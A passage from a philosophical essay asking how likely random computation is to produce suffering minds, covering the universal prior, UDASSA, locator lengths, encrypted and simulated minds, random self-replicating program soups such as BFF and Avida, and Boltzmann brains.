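where K(locator) is the length of the shortest program that finds the pattern when it has the world's history as input. This measure is the universal prior of the observer-moment, as far as it comes from programs that go through that world. Other worlds and other locators add contributions of their own.

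Finney estimated that the locator for a human experience could be shorter than 1,000 bits, with about 300 of them specifying a brain-sized region of space. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, or 4 × 10^83 litres, so specifying one litre takes about 278 bits, close to his figure. Specifying one tenth of a second since the Big Bang takes another 62, for a total of 340.

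Suppose the pattern of an experience takes a billion bits to write out directly (an invented number). We try to read that pattern from the brain having the experience and from a cup of coffee.

| Bits needed for | Brain | Cup of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| World program | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Place and time | 340 | 340 |
| Rules for reading the pattern | 5,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 7,340 | 1,000,002,340 |

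The locator can read the brain with a few general rules, because the same kind of electrical change means the same kind of thing in billions of places. The coffee molecules have no regular relation to the experience, so the locator needs a table with a separate entry for everything, as it did for the gas molecules. The brain therefore contributes 2^999,995,000 times as much measure as the coffee.

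The coffee is a false positive. Its locator prints the experience only because the table already contains it, and it would print the same thing if somebody poured the coffee away. The brain's locator would fail without the brain. To test whether a process runs a mind, we can therefore check whether having the process as input makes the program for the mind shorter. (A locator could save bits by ignoring the coffee and reading the brain across the table, but then it has found the brain.)

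The same test deals with a world that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Its program is very short, and every possible experience eventually appears in it as a number. But the locator has to specify which number, and that takes about as many bits as the experience itself.

The test stops working for very small minds. If a pattern has only 500 bits, a program that prints it directly is shorter than one that uses 7,340 bits to specify a world and locate the pattern in it. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, makes this point about animals with very few neurons. A 500-bit experience gets most of its measure from programs that contain no world, and reading it from a brain has little advantage over reading it from coffee. How much this matters depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer.

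Finney found a more awkward problem in the many-worlds interpretation, which Deutsch's thought experiment assumes. The locator has to find the right history as well as the right place, and the number of histories at least doubles with every split. Histories that differ only in a distant galaxy contain the same observer-moment, so their contributions add up. If an experience occurs in 2^100 of 2^200 equally weighted histories, the total is 2^-100, compared with 2^-200 for a single history. But Finney feared that the share of histories containing a given experience was more like one in 2^(2^100), in which case a program that printed the experience directly would be far shorter than one that located it. He called this a serious problem, though he thought the argument too speculative to count against many-worlds, and he hoped that the set of histories had some structure that a short locator could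 use.

### UDASSA

*UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) combined the universal prior with a rule that connects it to experience. The rule, which Finney called the absolute self-selection assumption, is to think of your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. The combination became known as UDASSA. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* adds that exact copies count, because an object has more measure the more often random programs produce it.

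Finney's version also rests on the strong assumption that only patterns of information exist, including numbers, universes and observers, and that the universal prior gives each its measure. His guiding principle is that "you are more likely to be a high measure information object", and he admits that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. He answers by comparing only objects that resemble us in nature and complexity.

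Paul Christiano arrived at the same idea in April 2011, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. According to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki, Dai pointed out the similarity in a comment, and Christiano then added a note crediting him. By then Dai had dropped UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates whole policies and does not ask which observer it is likely to be.

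Christiano describes a person's experience by a pair (U, x), where U describes a universe and x gives the person's location in it. He applies the prior directly to experiences, whereas many theories first weight universes by simplicity and then count the observers in each. This avoids a problem with infinite worlds. If infinitely many rooms each contain a copy of you, you cannot assign the rooms equal probabilities that add up to one. Under UDASSA, most room numbers take many bits to write down, so the rooms' weights shrink and their sum stays finite.

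Giving minds less measure when they are harder to locate has some odd results. Finney noticed that large, slow minds would have more measure than small, fast ones, because they are easier to locate. He tentatively accepted this, and concluded that moving one's mind to a tiny, very fast computer might be like taking a large chance of dying. A person's measure would also be higher near an easily described landmark, so it could change as they walked around a park.

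### The computer two atoms thick

Christiano's main example is a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person. It can split down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick, that both continue the simulation. If two thin computers count for more than one thick one, something morally important happens during the split, and it is hard to say exactly when.

UDASSA avoids this by counting the thick computer twice from the start. Suppose it takes 300 bits to point to a layer of atoms. The thick computer has two layers, each with its own 300-bit locator, so it contributes 2 × 2^-300, or 2^-299. After the split, each thin computer contributes 2^-300, so the total is still 2^-299.

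Dai thought this view had an unacceptable consequence. Suppose you learn that you are a simulation on the thick computer. The person running it offers either to move you to a thin one or to toss a coin and shut you down on heads. If measure is all that matters, you should be indifferent between the two, even though you would never notice the move.

A critic of the example questioned the assumption that a locator is a set of coordinates. It could also be a program that finds the computer once and then follows it through time. Suppose this program is 300 bits long, which gives the computer a measure of 2^-300. If a layer of atoms wears away, the program needs no extra instructions to follow what is left, so the measure stays the same. If the computer splits, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half has a measure of 2^-301 and the total is still 2^-300. Both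 kinds of locator keep the total constant when the computer splits, which was Christiano's aim, but only coordinates make thickness valuable in itself. Whether thickness matters under UDASSA depends on which kind of locator is shorter, and nobody has worked that out.

### Almond's encrypted mind

Almond imagines a mind in a virtual world that encrypts itself step by step, making the mind a little harder to detect each time. At some stage, a program that finds the mind would have to be as long as the mind itself. Almond thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the mind stops existing at that stage or any other. The mind would not feel any different, but he proposes that its measure falls gradually, because a smaller and smaller share of all possible finding programs would find it.

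Almond supports this with a bet. Two simulated copies of you are about to open a box, and one will see a red ball, the other a blue one. You do not know which copy you are. Somebody then encrypts the blue-ball copy more and more heavily. If at some point you could no longer be that copy, there must be a cut-off, and Almond sees no reasonable place to put it. He therefore lets the probability of blue decline steadily. The argument works against a sudden cut-off, but it does not rule out the odds staying even for as long as both computations run.

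A harder case uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker in which such a system runs a simulated brain while the only key is in another galaxy. To anyone nearby, the computer appears to turn random-looking strings into other random-looking strings. Under the interpretation in *UDASSA*, the mind keeps some measure because a locator can first find the key and then decode the computation. The locator has to contain two addresses instead of one, so if each takes 340 bits, the factor for location falls from 2^-340 to 2^-680. Destroying the key would not change much, because the locator could read it at an earlier time.

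The locator may not even need the key's address. The universal prior ignores running time, so a locator could try every key until a mind appeared. The instructions for such a search are short, even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe. Ordinary encryption relies on the search taking too long, so it should barely lower a mind's measure under the universal prior but would lower it greatly under a speed prior.

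The exception is a random key as long as the data, used only once. Every possible mind of that length then results from some key, and no search can tell which one is right. If the key exists nowhere in the world, the locator has to contain it, and the encrypted mind is in the same position as the one in the coffee. The same is true of random memory contents, since any string of gibberish is an encryption of any mind of the same length under a suitable key. This is the triviality argument again, except that the key now adds to the length of the locator.

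### Comparing brains with digital copies

Leuenberger uses the same prior to compare the materials that minds run on. He took the two-part program from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who argued that a theory of everything is complete only if it includes instructions for finding the observer.

In the 2021 essay, a scientist scans your brain and runs a simulation of you in a simulated copy of your room. You and the simulation talk by video and agree that neither of you can tell which is the original. The room has a red door and a blue door. If the original leaves by the red door, he receives a large reward, but if the simulation leaves by it, it is tortured to death. The blue door brings neither reward nor pain.

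Leuenberger divides the shortest program for your experience into four parts, which generate the physical history of the universe, find your mind in it, work out from the physical events which computations your mind performs, and derive the experience from those computations. He argues that the programs for a brain and for a computer simulation differ mainly in the third part. For a brain, a program that recognises moving electric charges is already close to recognising nerve signals. For a computer, it has to interpret the charges as binary numbers, and those numbers as the shapes and voltages of simulated neurons, through several layers of software. If this makes the program δ bits longer, the odds that you are the original are 2^δ to one. A difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one, and he expects the true difference to be much larger, so he leaves by the red door.

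Leuenberger did not measure δ, and he admits that nobody can calculate it accurately without knowing the final laws of physics and how the brain works. The layers of software may also add less to the locator's length than he assumes. The simulator's code is presumably stored in the same building, so a locator could look it up, just as it could look up a distant key. Reading a brain also requires rules, which nobody has written. His advice also leads to a death by torture every time someone follows it, because the copy has the same evidence, reasons in the same way and chooses the red door.

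He interprets the result as a difference in the quantity of consciousness, not in the probability of being conscious at all. On the probability reading, a person could be certain of being conscious and be wrong. He accepts that minds with a low enough measure would be zombies for practical purposes.

The 2017 paper applies the idea to Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that we are probably simulated if simulated people greatly outnumber biological ones. Leuenberger multiplies each group's size by a "substrate dependent factor", the average measure of its minds given the physical history of the universe. With *S* simulated people, *R* biological people and factors *s* and *r*, the probability of being simulated is

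*S* × *s* / (*S* × *s* + *R* × *r*)

If there are a million simulated people for every biological one, counting each person equally makes it almost certain that you are simulated. If each simulated person's weighting factor is 2^20 (about a million) times smaller than a biological person's, the probability drops to about 49%.

### Interpretation as a choice

Tomasik also penalises complicated mappings, but does not think that there is a hidden fact for the penalty to reveal. On his view, physics is objective, while computations and consciousness are things we attribute to physical systems, much as we call actions good or bad. He proposes to use all interpretations of a system at once, and to weight each by its plausibility:

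value of the system = sum over interpretations of (value of the computation × weight of the interpretation)

The weights on a system's possible interpretations add up to one. An interpretation that takes K bits to specify could have a weight proportional to 2^-K, adjusted for reliability and for how the system would respond to other inputs. Suppose a process has only two plausible interpretations: a pain worth −90 that takes 100 bits to specify, and a pleasure worth +90 that takes 103. Their weights are then 8/9 and 1/9, so the value of the process is −80 + 10 = −70.

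Chalmers's conditions thus become matters of degree, and the pruned program still counts as running a mind, but with less weight. Because the weights add up to one for every system, a rock's total weight equals a brain's, and nearly all of the rock's weight goes to very simple computations. Tomasik thinks we could either value such computations so little that they hardly matter, or accept that they matter more in total than people and animals do, because they occur everywhere in physics.

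Percy objects that describing people differently should not change whether they are conscious. This does not trouble Tomasik, who denies that there is any deep fact about whether they are conscious. Those who believe there is such a fact can still use his weights to express uncertainty about which interpretation is correct, but they need a reason to think that shorter interpretations are more often correct.

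### Carlsmith's objections to UDASSA

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the universal prior may well be a good guide to which world we live in, but doubts that it is a good guide to who we are in that world. The formula with two exponents assumes that the shortest program for an experience first simulates a world and then extracts the experience from it. It also assumes that separate pieces of code do these two jobs, so their lengths add up. Carlsmith finds the first assumption plausible and the second doubtful, because a shorter program might use the same bits for both jobs. For example, the digits that encode the laws of physics could also serve as coordinates, and whoever lived at those coordinates would have an enormous measure.

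Even if both assumptions hold, nobody knows what the shortest locator looks like. It might select from points in space, computers or causal structures. Carlsmith points out that Christiano's verdict on the thick computer depends on the locator selecting from points in space. He says that a rough estimate of expected value is a simplified version of the full calculation, but guessing at the shortest locator feels more like making something up.

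This criticism weakens some results more than others. Changing the universal machine can easily add or remove 1,000 bits. The thick computer's advantage is one bit, and Leuenberger's million-to-one odds needed only 20, so a change of machine could reverse either result. The brain's advantage over the coffee was almost a billion bits, which only a machine designed for the purpose would reverse. The locator method is therefore much better at excluding rocks and coffee than at ranking two systems that both plausibly run minds.

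Carlsmith also objects to how UDASSA treats identical people. Suppose a million copies of a man wake up in numbered rooms, and the shortest locator for each copy uses his room number in binary. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four (1010). On the machine Carlsmith uses, each extra digit divides the weight by three, so each copy should think himself 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. Yet the copies are equally real and differ only in their room numbers.

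If one copy wakes in room 1 and another in room 2, whose number has one more digit in binary, each assigns a probability of 75% to being in room 1. Both accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, because its expected value is $5, but together they always lose $40. A defender of the weights could reply that they express how much we care about each copy, not where a copy should expect to be. The man in room 10 would then receive one twenty-seventh as much concern as the man in room 1 for the same headache, which Carlsmith compares to giving more weight to the interests of people with blond hair.

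## How probable an accidental mind is

One quick reply to Deutsch is that the chance of creating a mind in agony is too small to matter. The reply starts from the complexity of the idea "a mind in agony", which we can take to be the length, *C*, of the shortest program that can examine any computation and report whether it is such a mind. It then puts the share of random memory contents that are minds in agony at roughly 2^-*C*. Nobody could write a detector for agony in 500 bits, or about 62 typed characters, so the share must be smaller than 2^-500, or about 3 × 10^-151.

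The share may well be that small, but the argument does not show it, because recognising a mind in agony is a different task from running one.

### Recognising agony and producing it

Someone who had the detector could build a search program that lists all possible programs, runs each one for a while, applies the detector, and keeps running the first one found to be a mind in agony. Listing and running programs adds a fixed number of bits, *c*, so the search program has *C* + *c* bits. Since it runs a mind in agony, the share is at least 2^-(*C*+*c*). Up to a constant factor, then, 2^-*C* is only a lower bound on the share, though the quick reply treats it as an estimate.

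The true share could be much higher, because producing one example of something can be much easier than recognising every example. The three characters :-) make a face, but a program that finds faces in photographs is far longer. Similarly, a short program might run a mind in agony even if every reliable detector of agony is long.

The search program does not need the detector. It could run every program in turn, as Schmidhuber's method of phases does, and it would eventually reach every possible suffering mind. Such a program contains no reference to minds and might take only a few hundred bits on a convenient machine. With unlimited time and memory, then, the complexity of agony hardly limits the share.

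A limit on running time makes suffering minds rarer again. There are about 2^301 strings of up to 300 bits, too many for any real computer to search, so the lower bound no longer applies. The probability then depends on the length of the programs that reach a suffering mind quickly, which we cannot infer from the length of a detector.

Researchers have measured how misleading such estimates can be for a much simpler property, self-replication. In the software system Avida, short programs written with a set of 26 instructions copy themselves, mutate and compete. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) explains that researchers usually wrote the starting programs by hand because they assumed that a self-replicator would never arise by chance. A typical hand-written program has 15 instructions, or about 70 bits. If it were the only self-replicator of that length,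 a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

The known self-copying program is far from the only one. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) describes a test of a billion random 15-instruction programs, of which 58 copied themselves. That is one in 17 million, or about 2^-24, so the estimate from the known example was too low by a factor of about 10^14.

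C G and colleagues then tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions. Of these, 914 copied themselves, which is one in 228 million, or about 2^-28. No program of seven instructions did. In any ordinary programming language, a test for self-replication would be much longer than the 28 bits that measure how rare self-replicators are, since 28 bits is less space than four typed characters take.

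Suffering may be nothing like self-replication, and every program that suffers may be long and complex. To find out, we have to look at what is needed to produce a mind.

### Ways of writing a mind

The most direct way to specify a mind is to write out the state of a brain. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, the connections through which neurons influence each other. If one bit were enough for each synapse, the list would take 10^14 bits, and the chance that random bits match it would be one in a number about 30 trillion digits long. The list is probably longer than necessary, because a brain can lose many synapses without much effect. Turing estimated that a program that converses like a person would take 100 megabytes, 125,000 times less than the list.

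A genome is also much shorter than the list of synapses. Human DNA has about three billion positions, each with one of four letters, so it takes about 6 × 10^9 bits to write down. That is too few bits to specify every synapse, so growth and experience must produce most of the wiring. But a program that starts from a genome must also simulate a living cell and the surroundings it grows in, for as long as a brain takes to develop. Nobody knows how many bits this adds.

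The third possibility is that the program specifies the laws of a simple world and minds evolve there. Such laws can be very short. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is either live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. These rules are enough to build a universal machine. On Deutsch's computer, the rest of the random memory could serve as the starting state, which would add nothing to the length of the program. But nobody knows how short the laws of a world with minds can be, or how often a random starting state leads to minds.

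Evolution also takes time. Tomasik, in an essay on Reducing Suffering, estimates that Earth has about 10^30 bacteria. A simulation that took one step per bacterium per day for four billion years would need about 1.5 × 10^42 steps. At a billion steps a second, this would take more than 10^25 years. Minds might evolve in a much smaller world, but the simulation would need about 10^28 times fewer steps to finish in a day on the same computer.

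| What the program contains | Length in bits | Time before there is a mind |
|---|---|---|
| List of synapses | 10^14 or more | Almost none, given a brain simulator |
| Turing's conversing program | 8 × 10^8 | Almost none |
| Genome | 6 × 10^9, plus the chemistry | A simulated childhood, molecule by molecule |
| Laws of a simple world | Unknown, perhaps hundreds or thousands | Simulated evolution |

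The simple world may have the largest weight under the universal prior, but it no longer counts if someone switches the computer off after a day.

### What chance can reach

In *N* random bits, a given pattern of *k* bits occurs on average

(*N* − *k* + 1) × 2^-*k*

times, because it can start in *N* − *k* + 1 places and has a chance of 2^-*k* in each. In 16 random bits, for example, the pattern 1011 can start in 13 places, so it occurs 13/16 times on average.

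A memory of 10^12 random bits, or 125 gigabytes, should contain a given 40-bit pattern about once. With a thousand times as much memory, the pattern could be only ten bits longer. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the matter in the observable universe can hold about 10^90 bits. If all of them were random, they should contain a given pattern of about 299 bits once.

Even if the pattern exists somewhere in memory, the machine still has to run it. An instruction to jump to one of 10^12 places takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having that many places where the pattern could occur. A larger memory helps only if the machine can reach the pattern in some other way, such as by skipping everything that is not a valid instruction.

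The number of random programs the universe could have tested is also limited. Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations, or about 2^399, since the Big Bang. If every operation had tested a new random program, a specific 399-bit program would have turned up about once, and a specific 500-bit program would have had a chance of about 3 × 10^-31 of turning up. The real limit is much lower, because testing a program takes many operations.

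Blind chance would not produce a human genome, or a list of a brain's synapses, on any computer in a universe like ours. Human genomes exist because natural selection, unlike blind chance, kept what worked and built on it. Under the many-worlds interpretation, randomly produced programs that encode a genome or a list of synapses do run in some branches, but those branches have a tiny weight.

### Running every program

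A computer could also produce a suffering mind by systematically running all programs. Alex Altair discusses this possibility in *Computation Hazards*, a post that collects earlier ideas about harm arising merely from vast amounts of computation. One example is a program that predicts people by modelling them so accurately that the models are conscious and suffer.

Altair's example of a computation that runs almost everything is Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions using the universal prior. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Taken literally, it runs all algorithms, including those that are people in pain. Altair concludes that anyone who approximates it would have to work out in advance which algorithms are dangerous. A test program that tries every possible strategy in a complex enough game could raise the same problem.

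One proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a function that clears a program only if the program is certainly not a person. It could clear a program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100, for example. It could withhold clearance in any doubtful case, so it would not have to identify every person. But Altair points out that checking a program might involve running parts of it, or modelling a person for comparison, and could therefore create the mind the check was supposed to prevent.

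One commenter on the post dismissed the danger, saying that even a computer made from the whole solar system and powered by all the Sun's energy would not run anything sentient for long enough to matter. The proofs that games can imitate any computer rely on enormous boards, and the machines that fit on a normal chess or Go board are trivial. The commenter added that a brute-force calculation of the universal prior would never get past Turing machines with five or six states, because some of them run for so long before they halt.

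The last argument assumes that the computer finishes with the small machines before it starts on larger ones. Schmidhuber's phases avoid this problem because the programs take turns, but they still reach only short programs, and one the size of a genome would never get a turn. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second completes about 2^85 steps in a year. By then, the phases have reached programs of about 84 bits, which have run for a single step, while a 50-bit program has had about 17 billion steps in the latest phase.

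The commenter did allow for one kind of accident, in which a small program runs for a very long time, such as a Game of Life that continues until the board is empty. This is another example of the simple world. Altair conceded that running most algorithms is not realistic and that the case is mainly of philosophical interest. But Altair could not calculate how unlikely the danger is without knowing how small a program with moral status can be.

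### The simplest systems that can suffer

That minimum size affects the answer more than anything else. Suppose the simplest system that can suffer needs 400 fixed bits and a mind like ours needs 100 million (both numbers are invented). Each extra fixed bit makes a system half as common, so the simplest system is 2^99,999,600 times as common as a mind like ours. Unless human agony is worse by a comparable factor, almost all accidental suffering occurs in the simplest systems that can suffer.

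"Simplest" here means easiest to specify within the available time, not having the fewest parts. A short program with enough time to evolve animals would produce complex minds from very few bits. But on an ordinary computer that runs for a day, easily specified minds are likely to be small.

How small a mind can be depends on the theory of consciousness. Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner made this point in 2007 with their "small network argument". According to most theories, some feature makes a brain process conscious, such as signals that travel back to earlier stages of processing, or information that many parts of the system can use. For most of these theories, one can design a network of about ten neurons or fewer that has the feature. Supporters of the theory must then either accept that this network is conscious or admit that the theory leaves something out.

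A network of ten neurons is simple enough to fall roughly within the limits of what chance could produce. It has 90 possible directed connections. If each is absent, excitatory or inhibitory, there are 3^90 possible networks, and it takes about 143 bits to pick one. The program also needs instructions for simulating neurons, perhaps another few hundred bits. The chance is still tiny on any single computer, but far larger than the chance Turing's estimate implies.

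Most people find it hard to believe that ten simulated neurons can be in agony. They could add a requirement to the theory, such as a minimum number of neurons or a model of the self. A minimum number looks arbitrary unless something explains why one more neuron should make the difference. Requiring a model of the self is more plausible, but very simple programs can have a crude one, so the requirement has to specify how good the model must be. Deutsch tentatively ties consciousness to general intelligence, which would also exclude small networks. The shortest program that can suffer would then be as long as the shortest generally intelligent program, whose length is unknown.

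Tomasik also considers things much simpler than ten neurons. In the essay on Reducing Suffering that gives the number of bacteria, he argues that even atoms and electrons may deserve some moral weight, an idea he was sceptical of at first. His main argument is based on how many atoms there are. The observable universe has about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and there are about 10^10 people. If each atom has more than 10^-70 of a person's sentience, hydrogen matters more in total than humanity does.

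Tomasik also doubts that there is a line below which a process is too simple to count. Touching a hot stove triggers a reflex that pulls the hand away, and two protons close together repel each other. Both processes fit the description "if this condition holds, withdraw". He expects many people to answer that they care about neither. He replies that we would begin to care about the reflex if its effects spread widely through the brain, and that the effects of a proton collision can also spread.

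The argument from numbers works only if an atom's weight is not too small, and it gives no reason to choose 10^-70 over 10^-100 or zero. The lack of a sharp line does not support the argument either, because weight can fall gradually and still fall faster than the number of objects rises. Tomasik suggests that total suffering probably peaks at either the smallest or the largest scale, since a function needs a more complicated shape to peak in between, but his own counts easily allow a peak in between. If an insect has 10^-5 of a person's weight, a bacterium 10^-25 and an atom 10^-90, his 10^19 insects have a total weight of 10^14, compared with 10^10 for people, 10^5 for bacteria and 10^-10 for atoms.

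Another objection is that a state is conscious only if the system can reason about it, act on it and report it, which the philosopher Ned Block calls access-consciousness. Tomasik discusses this objection in an essay on Reducing Suffering about very simple parts of programs, where he imagines a short script that prints "I'm conscious that my input was 42". In a crude sense, the script can use and report its own state, so anyone who requires access must specify how sophisticated it has to be. Block wrote that access comes in degrees. The objection therefore raises the minimum size by an unspecified amount.

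Even a conscious process need not suffer. Tomasik considers a neural network in which several output neurons each favour a different action and the strongest output wins. We could describe the losing neurons as having frustrated desires, or equally as reporting how good each action looks, with no preference about the outcome. With a person, we can usually tell which description is right from their wider behaviour, but a very small network has almost none. Suffering is therefore hard to distinguish from pleasure in these small systems, which are the ones random memories would contain most often.

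The share of memory contents that suffer, *p*, can range from almost zero to almost one depending on which theory of suffering is correct, and we can't settle that by calculating with random bits. If only minds on the scale of Turing's estimate can suffer, *p* is one in a number with hundreds of millions of digits, at least for minds that start quickly. If a network of ten neurons is enough, *p* might be around 2^-400. If every physical operation involves a little suffering, then nearly all random contents suffer slightly, including those that crash at once, and so does the computer when it runs ordinary software.

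### Random programs that copy themselves

Several groups studying the origin of life have filled computers with random programs and looked for ones that copy themselves. Copying is all those programs do, but the experiments are the closest thing to a practical test of Deutsch's computer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) traces the idea back to John Koza, who noticed that a random search through Lisp programs could find self-replicators.

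*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long. Their language, BFF, extends the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, and the machine skips the rest. The instructions move two heads along the program, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one head to the other, and run loops. A program can therefore rewrite itself and whatever is next to it.

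In each round, or epoch, the computer picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited time, and splits it back into two. The experiment sets no goal and gives no reward. A program that copies itself onto its partner still becomes more common, because each run can turn one copy into two. The researchers compressed the soup to detect takeovers, since many copies of one program compress well.

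Self-replicators took over in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To check whether they had been there from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs, and only three showed a takeover. When they planted one hand-written replicator in each soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. About half of the runs still had a takeover without random mutation and with a fixed pattern of pairings. They concluded that self-replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

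A later paper by some of the same researchers revises this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for single replicators, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. The detector runs a program with a series of random partners for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks whether at least 48 of the program's 64 bytes survive in a consistent form. This let them compare the soup with generating random programs one after another.

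| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| The soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 makes it easier to place the two heads exactly 64 positions apart, so that each copied byte lands in the right place in the partner. The soup finds replicators about six times as fast as uniform sampling, but random sampling from a better mixture of bytes is faster still. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. Interaction does let a replicator spread once it exists. When they blocked programs from combining copied pieces into larger ones, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

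A program's length is also a poor guide to how likely its behavior is to arise by chance. A BFF program has 512 bits, so any particular one has a chance of 2^-512, even less than the 2^-500 in the quick reply to Deutsch. Yet about one random program in 29 million, or 2^-25, copies itself, because most of the bytes can take many different values without stopping the copying. The probability also depends on the programming language. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw a takeover within 1,000 epochs in almost every run.

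The researchers saw no replicators in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest replicator they could write by hand has 60 bytes. They designed a variant of the language that allows one of 25 bytes, but billions of executions still did not produce a replicator. Even 25 bytes may be too long to find by chance, since that is 200 bits and a few billion trials can be expected to match only about 32 fixed bits.

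They also tried an arrangement that looks more like Deutsch's computer, with one memory of 65,536 bytes and no separate programs. Eight processes kept starting at random places in the memory, and each ran until it hit an error or had completed 1,000 instructions. In another version of Forth, replicators that could spread through the whole memory appeared after about a minute, or 180 billion instructions.

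A mind is far less likely to arise by chance than any of this. A BFF soup of 131,072 programs running for 16,000 epochs provides about 2^31 opportunities, enough to find something with about 31 fixed bits by chance. Specifying one particular ten-neuron network takes 143 bits, not counting the instructions for simulating it, so finding it would take about 2^112 times as many opportunities. A mind on the scale of Turing's estimate would take more opportunities than any realistic number of soups could provide.

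Once a replicator exists, however, selection can build on it, and the limits on blind chance no longer apply. With enough space and time, a random memory might therefore get from 25 lucky bits to a nervous system. Avida gives some idea of how far evolution gets on a small scale. C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each of the 914 eight-instruction replicators, and almost all the replicators became better at reproducing. The 914 belong to two families that use different instructions to copy themselves, and only one family evolved any new abilities. These were simple logical operations on pairs of binary numbers, such as AND and OR, which Avida's designers had chosen to reward with extra running time. The BFF soups offer no such reward, and the programs that have evolved in them so far are other replicators.

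## Boltzmann brains and what switching the machine on adds

In a universe that lasts long enough, drifting particles pass through an enormous number of arrangements, and a few of these are brains. A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain-like state that arises by such a chance fluctuation instead of by evolution. It typically lasts only a moment and may contain false memories of a long life on a planet. If Boltzmann brains can suffer, the universe may already contain accidental suffering, and we have to ask how much flipping Deutsch's switch would add.

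### How rare a fluctuation is

The entropy of a system reflects how many microscopic arrangements look the same on a large scale. A gas that fills a box evenly has high entropy, because a great many arrangements of its molecules look like that. The chance of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is roughly proportional to

e^(-ΔS/k_B)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. If we measure the decrease in bits and call it *s*, this becomes 2^-*s*. Each bit of lost entropy halves the probability, just as each fixed bit does in a random memory.

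Suppose a box holds 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or right half. The chance that all of them are on the left is 2^-100. The chance that 50 particular molecules are on the left is 2^-50, so this smaller fluctuation is about 10^15 times as likely.

Ludwig Boltzmann proposed that the observable universe began as a fluctuation from higher entropy. As Jones and Müller (2024) recount in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Arthur Eddington pointed out that the same reasoning applies to much smaller fluctuations. A single brain having one coherent thought needs far less order than a universe full of stars, so it is exponentially more likely to arise this way. Albrecht and Sorbo later argued that some modern cosmological models predict exponentially more of these "Boltzmann brains" than ordinary observers.

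The physicist Carroll (2017) examines such models in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. According to the summary in *Realism about the external world*, the problem arises under two conditions: the universe must last forever, or at least much longer than 10^(10^66) years, and it must undergo random fluctuations that could create conscious observers. Stars burn out, so any one region produces evolved observers for only a limited time. If the fluctuations never stop, Boltzmann brains keep appearing and eventually outnumber the evolved observers. A waiting time of 10^(10^66) years corresponds to an entropy decrease of about 3.3 × 10^66 bits.

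### Carroll's argument

If most observers with your experiences are Boltzmann brains, it seems that you should believe you are one, but this inference needs a further principle. One example is Adam Elga's principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to being each of the observers whose situations you cannot tell apart. Suppose a theory predicts a million Boltzmann brains with your exact experiences for every evolved person who has them. Your chance of having evolved is about one in a million under this principle. But if you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of physics, including those of the evidence that led you to the theory, are an accident.

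Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because they cannot be both true and justifiably believed, and he concludes that we should reject them. He does not think the data rule them out, since a brain that fluctuated into existence could have exactly the data we have.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the theories are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. For example, suppose one theory implies that only one observation in a billion is as orderly as yours, and another implies that half are. Your orderly experience then favours the second theory by 500 million to one. Page admits that it is difficult to calculate the probability of one's observation under every serious theory, and that the prior probabilities are subjective. In the example, your observation is also treated as a random pick from all observations.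 Carroll thinks no choice of probabilities over observers can remove the problem of brains that match us exactly.

### One Bob and 10^90 copies

Under UDASSA, copies of an observer that are harder to locate have less measure, and so count for less. Most moments around 10^(10^66) years from now take about 3.3 × 10^66 bits to specify, whereas 340 bits were enough to specify the place and time of a human experience. A single Boltzmann brain at such a moment therefore has almost no measure.

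There may be infinitely many of these brains, but the weights of all the addresses in space and time add up to at most one. So however long the universe lasts, the total measure of the brains with a given experience is at most roughly the chance that a single address holds such a brain. By the fluctuation formula, that chance is extremely small.

The physicist Markus Müller goes further and treats the universal prior as a law of nature. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, starts from an observer's state, a string of bits that contains everything the observer perceives and remembers, consciously or not. He does not assume an external world. If your state is now *x*, the chance that you receive the bits *y* next is

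P(*y* | *x*) = P(*xy*) / P(*x*)

where P is a normalised version of the universal prior and *xy* is *x* followed by *y*.

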